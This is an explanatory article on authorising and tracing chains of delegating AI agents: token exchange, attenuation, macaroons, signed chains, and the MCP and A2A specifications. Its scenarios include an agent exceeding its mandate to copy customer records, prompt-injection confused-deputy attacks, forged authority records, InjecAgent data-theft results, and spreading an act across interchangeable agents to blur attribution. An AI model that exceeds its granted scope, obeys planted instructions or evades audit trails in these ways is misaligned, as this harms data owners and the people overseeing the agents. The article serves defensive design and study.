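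Leaving out the expiry time and a few other fields, C ends up with this:

```
{
  "sub": "shop-owner",
  "aud": "supplier-portal",
  "scope": "prices.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-C",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-B",
      "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
    }
  }
}
```

Here "sub" is the subject, "aud" is the service the token is meant for, and "act" is the actor. The outermost "act" entry is the agent now using the token, and each entry nested inside it is an earlier agent. The server signs the whole token, so C can't remove B from the list.

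RFC 8693 forbids the portal from using this history when it decides whether to grant a request. A service may consider only the top-level fields and the current actor, and must treat earlier actors as information only. If the supplier had banned B after a dispute, it could not refuse C's request on the ground that B was in the chain. The rule applies to the service that receives the token, so the authorisation server can still refuse to issue a token to anyone who comes by way of B. The nested names are therefore more useful for a later investigation than for the portal's decision.

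The standard makes an agent's proof of its own identity optional and lets a server issue a new token that doesn't mention the agent, so a company can adopt token exchange and still have impersonation. A token can also contain a "may_act" field, which specifies who may act for the subject. The owner's server could use this field to let B take over from A and turn away everyone else.

The IETF's main work on agents reuses these existing parts. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) puts the user in "sub" and the agent in another standard field, "client_id", and requires services to take both into account. It treats forwarding a token as bad practice, because anyone who finds the token in a log file or crash report could reuse it, and says the tool should exchange it for a new one. Inside a single company's systems, it also suggests using a token that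 works for only one transaction, so that the token no longer matches if someone changes the amount of the order.

They would also keep every credential away from the language model. The software around the model attaches credentials to requests, so a malicious web page can't cause the model to reveal them.

If A asks the owner in a chat window whether it may place an order, Kasselman and colleagues do not count a typed "yes" as authorisation. The agent has to turn that answer into a grant from the authorisation server, for example through a prompt on the owner's phone that the agent can't tamper with. They acknowledge that the standard for such prompts is poorly suited to questions that come up mid-task, which is when a delegating agent is most likely to ask them.

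This is fairly easy when everyone uses the same authorisation server. If B's company and the supplier use different servers, B first exchanges its token for a signed statement addressed to the supplier's server, then presents that statement there to get a token for the portal. The supplier's server has to trust the server that signed the statement, a problem Reece treated as the general case between companies.

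### Permissions that can only shrink

Token exchange records who is acting. Identifying the agents would not by itself have stopped D from opening the customer records, so the token's scope matters at least as much.

Let Sᵢ be the set of requests that a service would accept from the i-th agent in the chain. Attenuation is the rule that

Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ for every i.

Each agent may do only what the agent before it may do. If Sₙ is the set of actions agent n may take, with A as agent 1 and D as agent 4, then S₄ ⊆ S₃ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ S₁. If A's credential excludes the customer records, no later handover can grant access to them.

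RFC 8693 leaves the scope of the new token to the authorisation server's policy. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) would bar the server from granting any capability that the earlier token lacked, and would require every exchange to narrow the token in some way. A shorter lifetime alone would meet the second requirement, so a sub-agent could receive all of its parent's permissions with an expiry only a minute earlier.

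To apply the rule, the server must compare two scopes. Cruz makes this simple by giving each action an exact name, such as "search.web", and allowing no wildcards, so the server only has to check whether every name on the new list is also on the old one. This check doesn't work for an instruction like "use reputable suppliers".

Macaroons, a token format that researchers at Google introduced in 2014, avoid the comparison. Any holder can add restrictions without contacting a server, but no holder can remove them. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short value from a secret key and a piece of text in such a way that nobody can work out the key from the value.

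The portal picks a secret key K and gives the owner a token made of an identifier and the value s₀. To add a restriction, the holder uses the current value as the key for the next calculation:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction 1)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, restriction 2)

The holder then passes on the identifier, the list of restrictions and only the latest value. The portal knows K, so it can repeat the whole calculation and compare the results. If they match, it checks the request against every restriction on the list. An agent that received s₂ and wanted to drop restriction 2 would need s₁, which it never had and can't calculate.

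In the chairs example, the owner's account starts with everything the portal allows, including the customer records that it should not. The restrictions could then build up like this:

| Handover | Restrictions added | What the receiving agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner to A | Chair listings and chair orders only; at most 2,000 euros in total | Buy chairs for up to 2,000 euros |
| A to B | No orders | Read all chair listings |
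| B to C | Price pages only; valid until 6 p.m. | Read chair prices, no spending |
| C to D | None | Read chair prices, no spending |

Each agent's scope is the part of the previous agent's scope that the new restrictions also permit, or Sᵢ₊₁ = Sᵢ ∩ Rᵢ₊₁, where Rᵢ₊₁ is the set of requests those restrictions permit. This intersection can't include anything outside Sᵢ, so attenuation holds automatically. C added no restrictions and the supplier's settings were careless, but D still can't open a customer record because the first handover excluded those records.

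But A had to write that first restriction, turning the owner's request for chairs at a given price into "chair listings and chair orders only". If A had written only "at most 2,000 euros", it and every agent after it would have had the authority to copy the records, since copying costs nothing. Kasselman and colleagues expect the agent to translate its task into permissions before it asks for access, but their draft leaves the method, which is probably the hardest part, out of scope.

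Attenuation as a set relation also doesn't limit totals. A could give B authority to spend 2,000 euros and give the same authority to a rival procurement agent. Neither has more than A had, yet together they can spend 4,000. To prevent this, the budgets A hands out must add up to no more than its own, and some party has to keep count across all of them. Traffic limits have the same problem. Cruz counts requests separately for each token, so ten sub-agents each allowed 50 requests an hour could make 500 between them.

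The Python Package Index, where programmers publish software written in Python, uses macaroons for its upload tokens. Macaroons are less suited to a chain of strangers. Only someone who has the secret key K can check one, although a newer format called Biscuit uses digital signatures that anyone with the issuer's public key can check. An ordinary macaroon also works for whoever holds a copy, and its restrictions don't show who that is. In the table, C's and D's tokens are identical, so the portal could not detect D from them.

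### A limit on further hops

An owner might accept one subcontractor but not four. A credential can enforce such a limit if it contains a counter that the holder cannot change.

In Cruz's design, the original agent's token has depth 0. Each time an agent exchanges a token for a new one, the authorisation server adds one to the depth, copies the list of earlier agents and appends the new agent to it. The token also has a maximum depth. The server must refuse an exchange that would exceed it, and the service that receives a request must check the limit again.

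A has depth 0, B has depth 1 and C has depth 2. C's token lists A, B and C, and the portal checks that the number of names is one more than the depth. If the owner sets the maximum depth at 2, the server refuses when C asks for a token for D, because D's depth would be 3.

Each action can have its own limit, from 0 to 10. The owner could let two further agents read prices but set the limit for placing orders at 0, so A would have to place any order itself. Cruz puts the depth in a top-level field of the token, which also fits RFC 8693's rule that services may not base decisions on the nested actors.

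A hop limit controls credentials but doesn't stop agents from starting others. C can still start D on its rented server and fetch the price pages for D, so the portal deals only with C. If C's token is a bearer token, C can give D a copy. Tying the token to a key makes this harder, but C could share the key as well. The record would then name C, so C's seller would at least have a reason to care what D did.

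### When every hop signs

In token exchange, the list of agents is only as reliable as the server that wrote it. B never signs anything to confirm that it passed the work to C. If B's company later denies the handoff, the supplier has the server's record but no evidence from B.

A signed delegation chain fills that gap. For each handover, the delegating agent writes a small record containing the public key of the receiving agent, the permissions, an expiry time and a digital fingerprint of the record before it. The delegating agent then signs the record with its own private key. For the chairs, the chain would have three entries:

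| Entry | Signed by | Receiving key | Permissions | Further hops allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner | A's | Buy chairs for up to 2,000 euros | 2 |
| 2 | A | B's | Read chair listings | 1 |
| 3 | B | C's | Read chair prices | 0 |

When C sends a request to the portal, it attaches all three entries and signs the request. The portal uses the owner's public key, which is on file in her account, to check her signature on entry 1. It then uses the key named in entry 1 to check the signature on entry 2, and the key named in entry 2 to check the signature on entry 3. It confirms that no entry grants more than the one before it, that no entry has expired and that the fingerprints match. Finally, it uses the key named in entry 3 to check the signature on the request, and confirms that entry 3 permits what C is requesting.

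Suppose C tries to cheat. If it edits entry 3 to add the customer records, B's signature no longer matches. If it removes entry 2 to hide A, the fingerprint in entry 3 points to a missing record, and the owner's entry doesn't name B. C could drop entry 3 and present only the first two, which allow more, but entry 2 names B's key, and C cannot sign a request as B. If C signs a fourth entry for D, the portal rejects it because entry 3 allows no further hops.

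The portal can do all this without contacting any server, so Reece's objection that the issuer's server might be slow or down no longer applies. B would also find it hard to deny the handover, unless someone had stolen its key. However, the supplier sees every party in the chain, including the subcontractor whose name B's company would prefer to keep private. The portal recognised the owner's key only because she was already a customer, so the problem of first contact remains.

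Several projects from 2026 build on this idea. Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) begins with a signed record of a person's approval and adds a signed entry for each agent that takes over the work. It mainly provides a record that anyone can verify offline. The Agent Identity Protocol uses an ordinary signed token for a single hop and, for longer chains, a Biscuit token, which can carry narrowing permissions. The Agent Passport System focuses on enforcing attenuation, so that authority can only decrease at each transfer. The IETF's working draft instead relies on OAuth and existing standards for identifying software.

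### What exists and what is still a draft

In early December 2026, most of the agent proposals were still under discussion, while the older parts they rely on were already in use. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it or another document replaces it. A draft is considerably more likely to become a standard once an IETF working group adopts it.

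| Proposal | Date | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Macaroons | 2014 | In use for some services' tokens |
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | January 2020 | Published standard |
| South and colleagues' delegation credential | January 2025 | Research proposal |
| OpenID Foundation white paper | October 2025 | Recommendations, not a specification |
| Cruz's profile for OAuth | February 2026 | One person's draft, due to lapse on 6 August |
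| Kasselman and colleagues' IETF draft | Last version July 2026 | Adopted by a working group and continued under a new name |
| AAuth | July 2026 version | One person's draft, due to lapse on 5 January 2027 |
| NIST's design tenets | October 2026 | Blog post |

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed a credential that extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. The user issues the signed credential, which contains the agent's identity, properties and permissions, along with information about the user. South and colleagues also want software to translate permissions written in ordinary language into rules that a service can enforce and an auditor can read. A person could have separate credentials for work and private life, so an assistant couldn't use a confidential work document to fill in a personal form.

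The OpenID Foundation's paper, with South as lead editor, followed nine months later. According to South, existing OAuth methods work well when a single organisation controls access and the user is present, but may fall short when agents cross organisational boundaries or work on their own for long periods. There was no clear way to narrow scope when agents started other agents. No popular protocol supported an agent that serves a whole team, such as one in a shared chat channel whose members have different permissions.

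In later comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the paper as a call to action. It pointed to a gap between what users and agents expect from identity systems and what companies have put in place.

The IETF draft has the broadest industry support of the agent-specific proposals. Six people from Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud business, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta wrote it. The WIMSE working group, which deals with the identity of software across different systems, adopted it in 2026. The original version by Kasselman and colleagues is now archived, and its successor is named after its central concept, the Agent Identity Management System. The draft gives each agent a single stable identifier and short-lived credentials tied to a key, and it requires logs that reveal tampering. Many of the underlying pieces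 are mature. Kasselman and colleagues describe SPIFFE, the most established scheme for identifying running software, as widely deployed.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Anthropic, 2026) proposes a way to apply that framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement for each agent, and the service has to establish trust in the platform only once for that customer. For the manufacturer with 50 agents and 200 suppliers, this would replace 10,000 registrations with 200 arrangements, one with each supplier. The draft is an individual submission from August 2026.

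In *AAuth Protocol*, Hardt (2026) objects that an agent's identity under OAuth exists only at the server where it has registered, so GitHub does not recognize an identifier issued by Google. AAuth instead gives every running agent its own identifier and signing key. The agent signs each request, and any service can verify the signature from published keys without registering the agent first.

The user also chooses a "person server" to represent them. The agent proposes a mission in ordinary language, and the user and the person server approve it. When the agent requests access to something, the server compares the request with the mission and a log of the agent's earlier requests, then passes the decision to a person or an AI system.

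This gives AAuth an answer to the problem that Kasselman and colleagues leave open. "Buy chairs for at most 2,000 euros" doesn't have to be turned into a complete list of permissions in advance. If an agent on that mission asked for customer records, a person server could detect that they have nothing to do with chairs. But the decision then depends on someone's judgement, possibly an AI's, and a single company, the one running the person server, ends up with a detailed history of everything the user's agents have tried to do. That history would be very useful to the supplier's investigators, but the owner might not want the company to have it.

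Hardt defines the "person" as the user or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who is accountable for its actions. A court may or may not agree, but the definition requires the protocol to have somebody in that role.

The design also avoids some of the difficulty of first contact, because a service can accept what any person server reports about a user without a prior agreement. The service treats the same user name from two servers as two different people, so it can reliably recognise a returning customer, but it cannot verify from this that the customer is who the server claims.

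NIST took up the subject in February 2026, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to software agents, and asked for comments by 2 April. In a later post, NIST drew on the comments and observed that many of the challenges have troubled identity management for decades. The second post in NIST's series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October.

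NIST's project, as proposed, would help only at the start of the chain in the chairs example. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might. A's provider could use the project's results to control its own agents, but C came from a marketplace abroad and D from a rented server, so the project would not cover either.

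The IETF discussed longer delegation chains at its San Francisco meeting in November, in an exploratory session on how agents use delegation and how to trace it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents came up repeatedly there. She asks why anyone wants to identify an agent and what that means for the person it acts for, which the proposals rarely start from. The IETF uses such sessions to gauge whether there is enough interest and agreement to start a working group.

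## What does a verified chain fail to prove?

One reason to identify agents is so the last service in a chain can check that a request stays within what the person who started it allowed. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tested such checks in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* by sending an invented medical claim through four agents. A client asked for reimbursement, the patient's agent set out what the claim allowed, the hospital's agent validated it, and the insurer's agent decided whether to pay.

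The insurer's agent deals directly only with the hospital's, so it can verify that the hospital sent the request but may not be able to tell whether the patient's agent approved the amount. The researchers therefore added protection in layers, and each row of the table includes the protections in the rows above it.

| Layer | What it adds | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
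| Baseline | Nothing beyond ordinary messages | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| Caller | A signed statement of who is sending and which claim it concerns | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| Authority | A protected record of the path and of what the patient's agent allowed | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| Request | The sender's signature on each message | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The 15 attacks included posing as another agent, changing the amount or the beneficiary, adding an unexpected agent to the path and resending an old request. The system rejected 14. In the one it accepted, the attacker gave the hospital's agent permission to approve the reimbursement, which the patient's agent had not granted. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but it did not compare each agent's permissions with the next one's, so it did not enforce attenuation. The researchers ran this attack against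 the path check alone. To get the change through the whole system, an outsider would have needed the key that protected the record.

The hospital's agent had that key because every component that created or checked the record shared it. In a separate test, it raised the limit from 120 to 9,000 euros, recalculated the value protecting the record and signed the request with its own key. Every check passed. The value was an HMAC, the same function that macaroons use, and anyone who can check an HMAC can also produce one. A valid value therefore showed that some holder of the key had made the record, but not that the patient's agent had. The signed chain for the chairs would have prevented this forgery, because B cannot sign as the owner.

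Five milliseconds is short compared with the seconds a model takes to respond, but the researchers timed everything on a single Windows computer and left out the network. They also fixed the path and keys in advance and kept the list of used requests in memory, so a restart would erase it. When they repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, the software rejected every attempt. This shows that the software behaves consistently, but not how likely it is to catch an attack nobody had thought of.

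### Permission and purpose

A verified chain does not prove that the owner wanted the action it permits. Suppose the owner wanted only chairs, but the only limit A wrote into the chairs credential was "at most 2,000 euros", which leaves the customer records open to every later agent. When D opens those records with C's key, the portal accepts the request because every signature in the chain is valid and the credential doesn't forbid it.

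Recording the purpose helps to some extent. *Mandato* (2026), a system of signed mandates for agents, gives every log entry a declared purpose, so that someone can later assess whether personal data was used for that purpose. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) ties each action to a structured record of what the person wanted. Its check catches a payment whose recipient was swapped after the record was made, but if the software that prepared the record chose the wrong recipient, the payment matches the record and goes through. The check doesn't cover the translation from ordinary language into the record, which is where A made its mistake.

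Valid purchase records also don't prove what the purchased item can do. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe a task that is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one read-only server. The payment, amount, order and delivery receipt all check out, but the server arrives with an administrator's credential. Zhu and Wang propose quarantining anything an agent acquires until software has determined what the acquired resource can do. C's rental of a server for D could have passed every payment check despite the same problem.

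A chain can also go out of date. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers an attacker who takes over agent A after it has delegated. B and C, the agents working for A, still hold valid credentials even though A's owner no longer controls it.

### Harmless actions, harmful together

An agent allowed to read confidential documents and send email outside the company can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Attenuation doesn't prevent this, because it compares one agent's permissions with the next agent's and doesn't check how an agent's actions combine.

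*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a gateway outside the model that every tool call must pass through. The gateway records the types of action agents in the chain take during the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a confidential file and then sending something outside. Agents further down the chain can add forbidden combinations but cannot remove any.

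Muruaga proves that if the list covers at least one necessary pair of actions for every prohibited outcome, no sequence of permitted actions can produce that outcome. The proof is short and looks right, but the guarantee depends almost entirely on the list being complete. Muruaga tested this with InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads. All 544 data-stealing attempts counted as successes without the gateway, none succeeded with the full list, and 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing.

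The benchmark also has 510 attacks that do direct harm, and 60.4% of those still got through, because a single permitted action was enough. Stopping them would require checking the action's details, such as who receives a payment.

In a second test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into the agent's work, as if the attacker controlled the model. Across office, banking, travel and chat tasks, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. The gateway also lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them.

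The gateway keeps no memory between sessions, so it won't detect when an agent reads a file in one session and sends it in the next. It also can't monitor calls that bypass it. D connects to the portal from a rented server, and the supplier can see D read records but not what D does with them afterwards.

Some harmful combinations would be hard to put on any list. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that combines someone's calendar, location, email and contacts and infers a relationship that doesn't appear in any one of them. The assistant was permitted to read each source, and the harm comes from what it inferred.

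### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Surapani and colleagues describe how this could happen when a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The agent mistakes the text for part of its job and passes the request to a finance agent, without mentioning that the user had allowed it only to read. The finance agent has a valid payment credential, so the bank pays.

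Every signature in this chain could be genuine. The first agent did ask the finance agent, and the finance agent was allowed to make payments. Reid and colleagues observe that the failure depends on the receiving agent treating the upstream request as authorized. They also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks the necessary permission sets up another agent that has it.

According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the agent should act with the user's permissions, not its own wider ones. If the finance agent had used a credential passed down from the user, the read-only scope would have blocked the payment. But specialised agents are useful partly because they have access of their own, and a credential passed down the chain does not limit the credentials an agent already holds.

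The invoice case is invented, but the weakness exists in commercial products. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security company AppOmni found it could copy corporate data and alter records by exploiting how agents in ServiceNow's business software discover one another. AppOmni's head of research on such software called this "expected behavior" under certain default settings, not a bug.

### Who wrote the list, and where do they live?

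C's credential shows that C had permission to read prices, but not who compiled the list of chairs that B received. Liu and Yu treat evidence of where an output came from as a separate kind. In their design, the operator's software computes and signs a fingerprint of each outgoing output, and the model never handles the key. Anyone holding the list can later check that this operator released exactly that text. If C passed off D's work as its own, the signature would tie C's operator to the list but would not reveal D.

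Liu and Yu also looked at who should sign the record of a handover. If only the company receiving the work signs, a thief with that company's key can claim to have been hired by anyone. Requiring the hiring company's signature as well stopped this, unless the thief had both keys. In a local test with 30 tasks, the extra evidence raised the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds. But the handover fails if the hiring company is offline or doesn't respond.

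Neither signature shows that the output is harmless. If a web page tricks an agent into writing something damaging, the operator's software signs it like anything else. Investigators also have to trust that software, and D's operator controls the software it uses to sign.

A signature may also lead to nobody the supplier can sue. *AIP* (2026), the paper behind the Agent Identity Protocol, notes that agents declare their own identities on the cards they use to introduce themselves over Agent2Agent, with nothing to back them up. Anyone can generate a key in seconds, use it for one job and discard it. A valid signature proves that the same key signed two messages, but not where the key's owner is or whether they can pay. Even a key registered to a company may belong to a shell. Without a bond or insurance behind the key, the supplier could win its case and recover nothing.

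### What a full chain gives away

Complete chains also expose people who have done nothing wrong. The signed chain for the chairs identifies the owner as well as the subcontractor that B's company would rather hide. If she had been looking for a wheelchair, every seller that B's search visited would hold signed evidence of her search, even those she never bought from.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof might show the portal that a registered customer had authorised the search without identifying the customer. According to *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), no mainstream agent protocol has a place to attach one. The paper proposes a format in which each hop could require its own proof, though each proof adds some delay. The proof also doesn't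 check the data it starts from, so if the list of registered customers contains invented people, it will hold for them too.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating harm by groups of agents, offers a compromise. Each organisation continuously publishes fingerprints of its log and discloses the contents only under legal process. A court can then check a disclosed log against the fingerprint published at the time, while competitors learn nothing about anybody's suppliers. For most chains this seems better than showing every name to every service, but it works only if the log is kept until somebody asks for it. Sardianos and colleagues consider the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping certain logs short compared with the time litigation takes. The supplier's nine-month search across four countries would outlast that minimum, so the log might already have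 been deleted when a court asked for it.

### What investigators could do with the record

Provenance can help investigators even if it doesn't prevent incidents, just as a bank statement helps them without preventing fraud. Liu and Yu intend their signatures for investigating incidents and revoking the right credentials afterwards, and don't claim that they prevent anything. For the supplier, a signed handover that B's company cannot easily deny is better evidence than a bare log of page requests.

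How much more the record can prove depends on who kept it. Linked fingerprints can show that nobody altered the entries in a log, but not that the operator recorded everything. Sardianos and colleagues assume that "the record is produced by the suspects". They would therefore put independent recorders at five points: when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to its memory or delegates. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap, but anything that happens outside those five points leaves none.

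They also limit what investigators may conclude from each grade of evidence. A sealed log from one recorder supports a description of events. A claim about cause requires replaying the run without the suspected agent to see whether the harm still happens. Naming a responsible person or company requires confirmation from recorders in separately controlled organisations, because an investigator relying on one operator's log could easily accuse the wrong party with great confidence.

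Replaying runs also helps with a tactic that Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering, which means spreading an act across interchangeable agents so that no single one was necessary. Let v(S) be the estimated probability that removing the agents in group S would have prevented the harm. For a whole group G, they calculate

ρ = [v(G) − the sum of v for each agent alone] ÷ v(G)

Suppose C had started three copies of D, each ready to copy the records if the others did not. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each scores 0, but removing all three prevents the copying, so the group scores 1. Then ρ = (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, which captures the group's effect even though no member made a difference alone. In the original chain, if nobody would have stepped in for a missing agent, removing any one of A, B, C or D would have prevented the copying, so each scores 1 and ρ = (1 − 4) ÷ 1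 = −3.

Nobody has yet built the whole system or calibrated ρ on real incidents. Replay may also be impossible when an agent relies on a commercial model that its provider changes without notice. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a similar combination of signed records and causal analysis, and notes that without certified records, whoever edits the log can frame someone else. Its numbers come from simulations.

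The supplier has one advantage with the copied records, because its portal's log comes from outside the chain. Together, the log and B's signature on the handover to C provide evidence from two independent organisations that C's key opened the customer records. That would justify asking the marketplace who C's seller is. But D made the requests using C's key, so C's seller can say that someone stole the key, and only C's own records could show otherwise.

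## What do the agent protocols of 2025 provide for accountability?

C's seller could settle the question of the stolen key only if it had kept records, and the protocols that connect agents largely let whoever runs each agent decide whether to keep them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, connects one agent to another. Separate protocols handle payments.

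In these specifications, MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. Much of what bears on accountability is marked SHOULD or MAY.

### From agent to tool

An MCP client is software that works for the agent, and an MCP server offers the client one or more tools. Suppose A's client connects to a server that looks up prices in the supplier's portal. The client names the tool to use, and the server queries the portal and returns the result.

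The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so a server can accept requests from anyone. The specification recommends OAuth for controlling access over the web. A server that runs on the user's own computer should take its credentials from that computer's settings.

The strictest accountability rule in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies when the price server, which holds A's token, next has to get into the portal. Forwarding that token would be easiest, but the server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". If it did, the portal would take the server's requests for A's, and a dishonest server could use the token anywhere that accepted it.

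Two further rules support the ban. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, explains that since June 2025 a client has had to name the server it wants a token for, and that the server must check that the token was issued for it. A portal that followed the same practice would reject a token issued for the price server.

The server still needs some way into the portal. peteski22 (2025) complained in *MCP's identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* that the June 2025 version forbade passing tokens on but offered no standard way to get a new one, so even official implementations could not follow the advice. Token exchange would solve this where both sides support it. But the server's operator could also use its own API key for every customer. The portal's log would then correctly name the operator but omit the shop owner, so the ban prevents false entries without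 guaranteeing complete ones.

The ban also applies only to servers, so it would not stop A from giving B a bearer token to use at the same price server.

### The July 2026 revision of MCP

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the 28 July 2026 revision of MCP as security hardening. The revision followed confused-deputy failures and confusion over which service a token was for. WorkOS says tokens remain short-lived and tied to one server.

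Several of the changes make it easier to work out who did what. Clients used to register automatically with each new authorisation server. The preferred method in MCP is now for a client to use a web address as its identifier, where the server looks up the client's details and public key. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a post from an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, points out that this ties the client to a domain somebody demonstrably controls. An investigator can start from that domain.

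mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, a guide to the release candidate, adds that each web request must carry the name of the tool in its header. It also describes a fixed format for trace identifiers, the labels that let software match entries in separate logs. If the price server and the portal both recorded the same label, the supplier could connect a page request to the tool call behind it. The label wouldn't show who had authorised the call.

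Each request also includes information about the client, such as its name ("my-app" in the sample in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update*) and version number. The client supplies this name itself, so it is useful for debugging but weak evidence of identity.

One clarification works against narrow permissions. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, a client that asks for more access partway through a task should keep the scopes it requested before. This spares the user repeated prompts, but an agent that began by reading prices and later needed to place an order would end up with both permissions, possibly for the rest of the task.

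*MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes a separate option, added in June 2026, that lets a company's identity provider (the system its staff log in to) centrally grant access to approved MCP servers. It would help A's provider control its own agents, but not C, which came from a marketplace abroad.

### Agents that keep their workings private

A2A's designers assumed that agents from different companies would not reveal how they work, and the specification calls such agents "opaque". *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the client gets a description of the other agent, a task identifier and progress reports, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A could see that B was working on the chairs, but A2A would not show it that B had hired C. This suits B's company, which wants to hide its supplier.

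In A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, skills, web address and login requirements. The card also has a field for the organisation that provides the agent, but this field is optional in both version 0.2.1 (2025) and version 1.0 (March 2026). Two agents can therefore follow the protocol without either card naming an organisation.

Version 1.0 of A2A requires an agent to check every request against the caller's permissions. The caller's credentials travel in the header of the web request, and A2A messages have no standard field for identity. C could tell that B's software was calling, but the message would not identify the shop owner. B could write her name in a field for extra data, but C would have to trust B that it was correct. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska had to add their own protected record of the path to carry a patient's permission through their four agents.

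Agent cards had no signatures in version 0.2.1. According to Ghumare, version 0.3 added them in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check one. The software rewrites the card in a standard layout, so that a stray space can't break the check, and then signs the result. Without a signature, an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the web address. If B delegated work to C using such a card, B's log would name the trusted agent even though the work went to someone else.

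Signing a card remains optional in version 1.0, and checking the signature is only recommended. Ghumare also stresses that a valid signature shows the card is unaltered, but the client still has to decide whether it trusts the organisation behind the key.

A2A also recommends audit trails for sensitive operations but does not require them, and it lets each agent decide which messages to store in a task's history. Messages sent before the task was created may be missing. If B told C in its opening message to stay away from customer data, the history might not include that instruction.

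Version 1.0 added a way for a client to list its past tasks. Ghumare notes that previously, a client that lost its task identifiers also lost track of the work. A could now ask B for every task it had delegated to B, but the list would leave out any work B had passed to C.

### When a task stops to ask for permission

A task in A2A has a state, such as "working" or "completed". One state means that the agent needs authorisation before it can continue, perhaps because it lacks a token or because a person has to approve a destructive step. If the client is itself an agent working for someone else, it can put its own task into the same state and pass the request back to them.

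Suppose that every handover in the chairs example used A2A, and that the supplier had locked the customer records properly:

1. D tries to open the records, and the portal refuses. D marks its task as needing authorisation and explains why.
2. C can't give permission, so it marks the task it is doing for B in the same way.
3. B does the same for A, and A shows the request to the shop owner.
4. The owner says no.

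This would be an improvement, because the owner would learn that an agent she had never heard of wanted customer records. But nothing requires the request to reach her. A2A lets each client pass the request up, ask another person or service, or supply the permission itself. C's seller could give D a login without telling the owner.

D would also have to recognise that it needed permission. In the original example, the supplier had carelessly left the records open to any account, so D had no reason to stop.

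AGNTCY credits version 1.0 with introducing this pause, but version 0.2.1 already had it. Version 1.0 mainly changed how the response to the pause is delivered. Under the 2025 text, the client obtained a new credential and supplied it in a later message. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* describes a product for version 0.3 that looks for the credential inside the message itself. That method could let every intermediate agent in a chain read and use the credential.

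Under version 1.0, the credential reaches the agent through a separate channel unless the parties agree otherwise. If they send it through the chain, the specification recommends tying it to the agent that requested it. The separate channel is safer but makes oversight harder, because an agent may resume work as soon as it has its credential. If D got permission directly, A, B and C might not find out until they next checked the task.

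### What the permission covers

If the owner says yes, she may mean only one supplier's records for one afternoon, and she may later change her mind. A2A's working draft, which AGNTCY quotes, "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of her permission. The published version 1.0 doesn't contain this sentence, but it also leaves the limits of authorisation to each agent.

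Under the draft, the limits could come from the agent's own software, the issuer of the credential, or an extension to A2A. The pause alone does not authorise anything, and a credential obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages in the same task. An agent that follows the draft therefore can't treat the owner's yes as permission for everything, but C's software and D's could still interpret her yes differently.

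A2A also lacks a field for the requested operation. A task has an identifier, a status, results, a message history and room for extra data. The client describes the work in ordinary text or files, and the receiving agent works out what to do. The Agent Card lists skills by name, but a request doesn't include the name of the skill it is for.

An MCP request contains the name of the tool, so a company can automatically block a tool called "export_customers" without interpreting any text. When one agent hands a task to another, the company would have only a sentence to check, such as "build a full profile of chair suppliers". AGNTCY concludes that a policy engine has nothing to evaluate at that point, so the first check comes when the receiving agent calls a tool.

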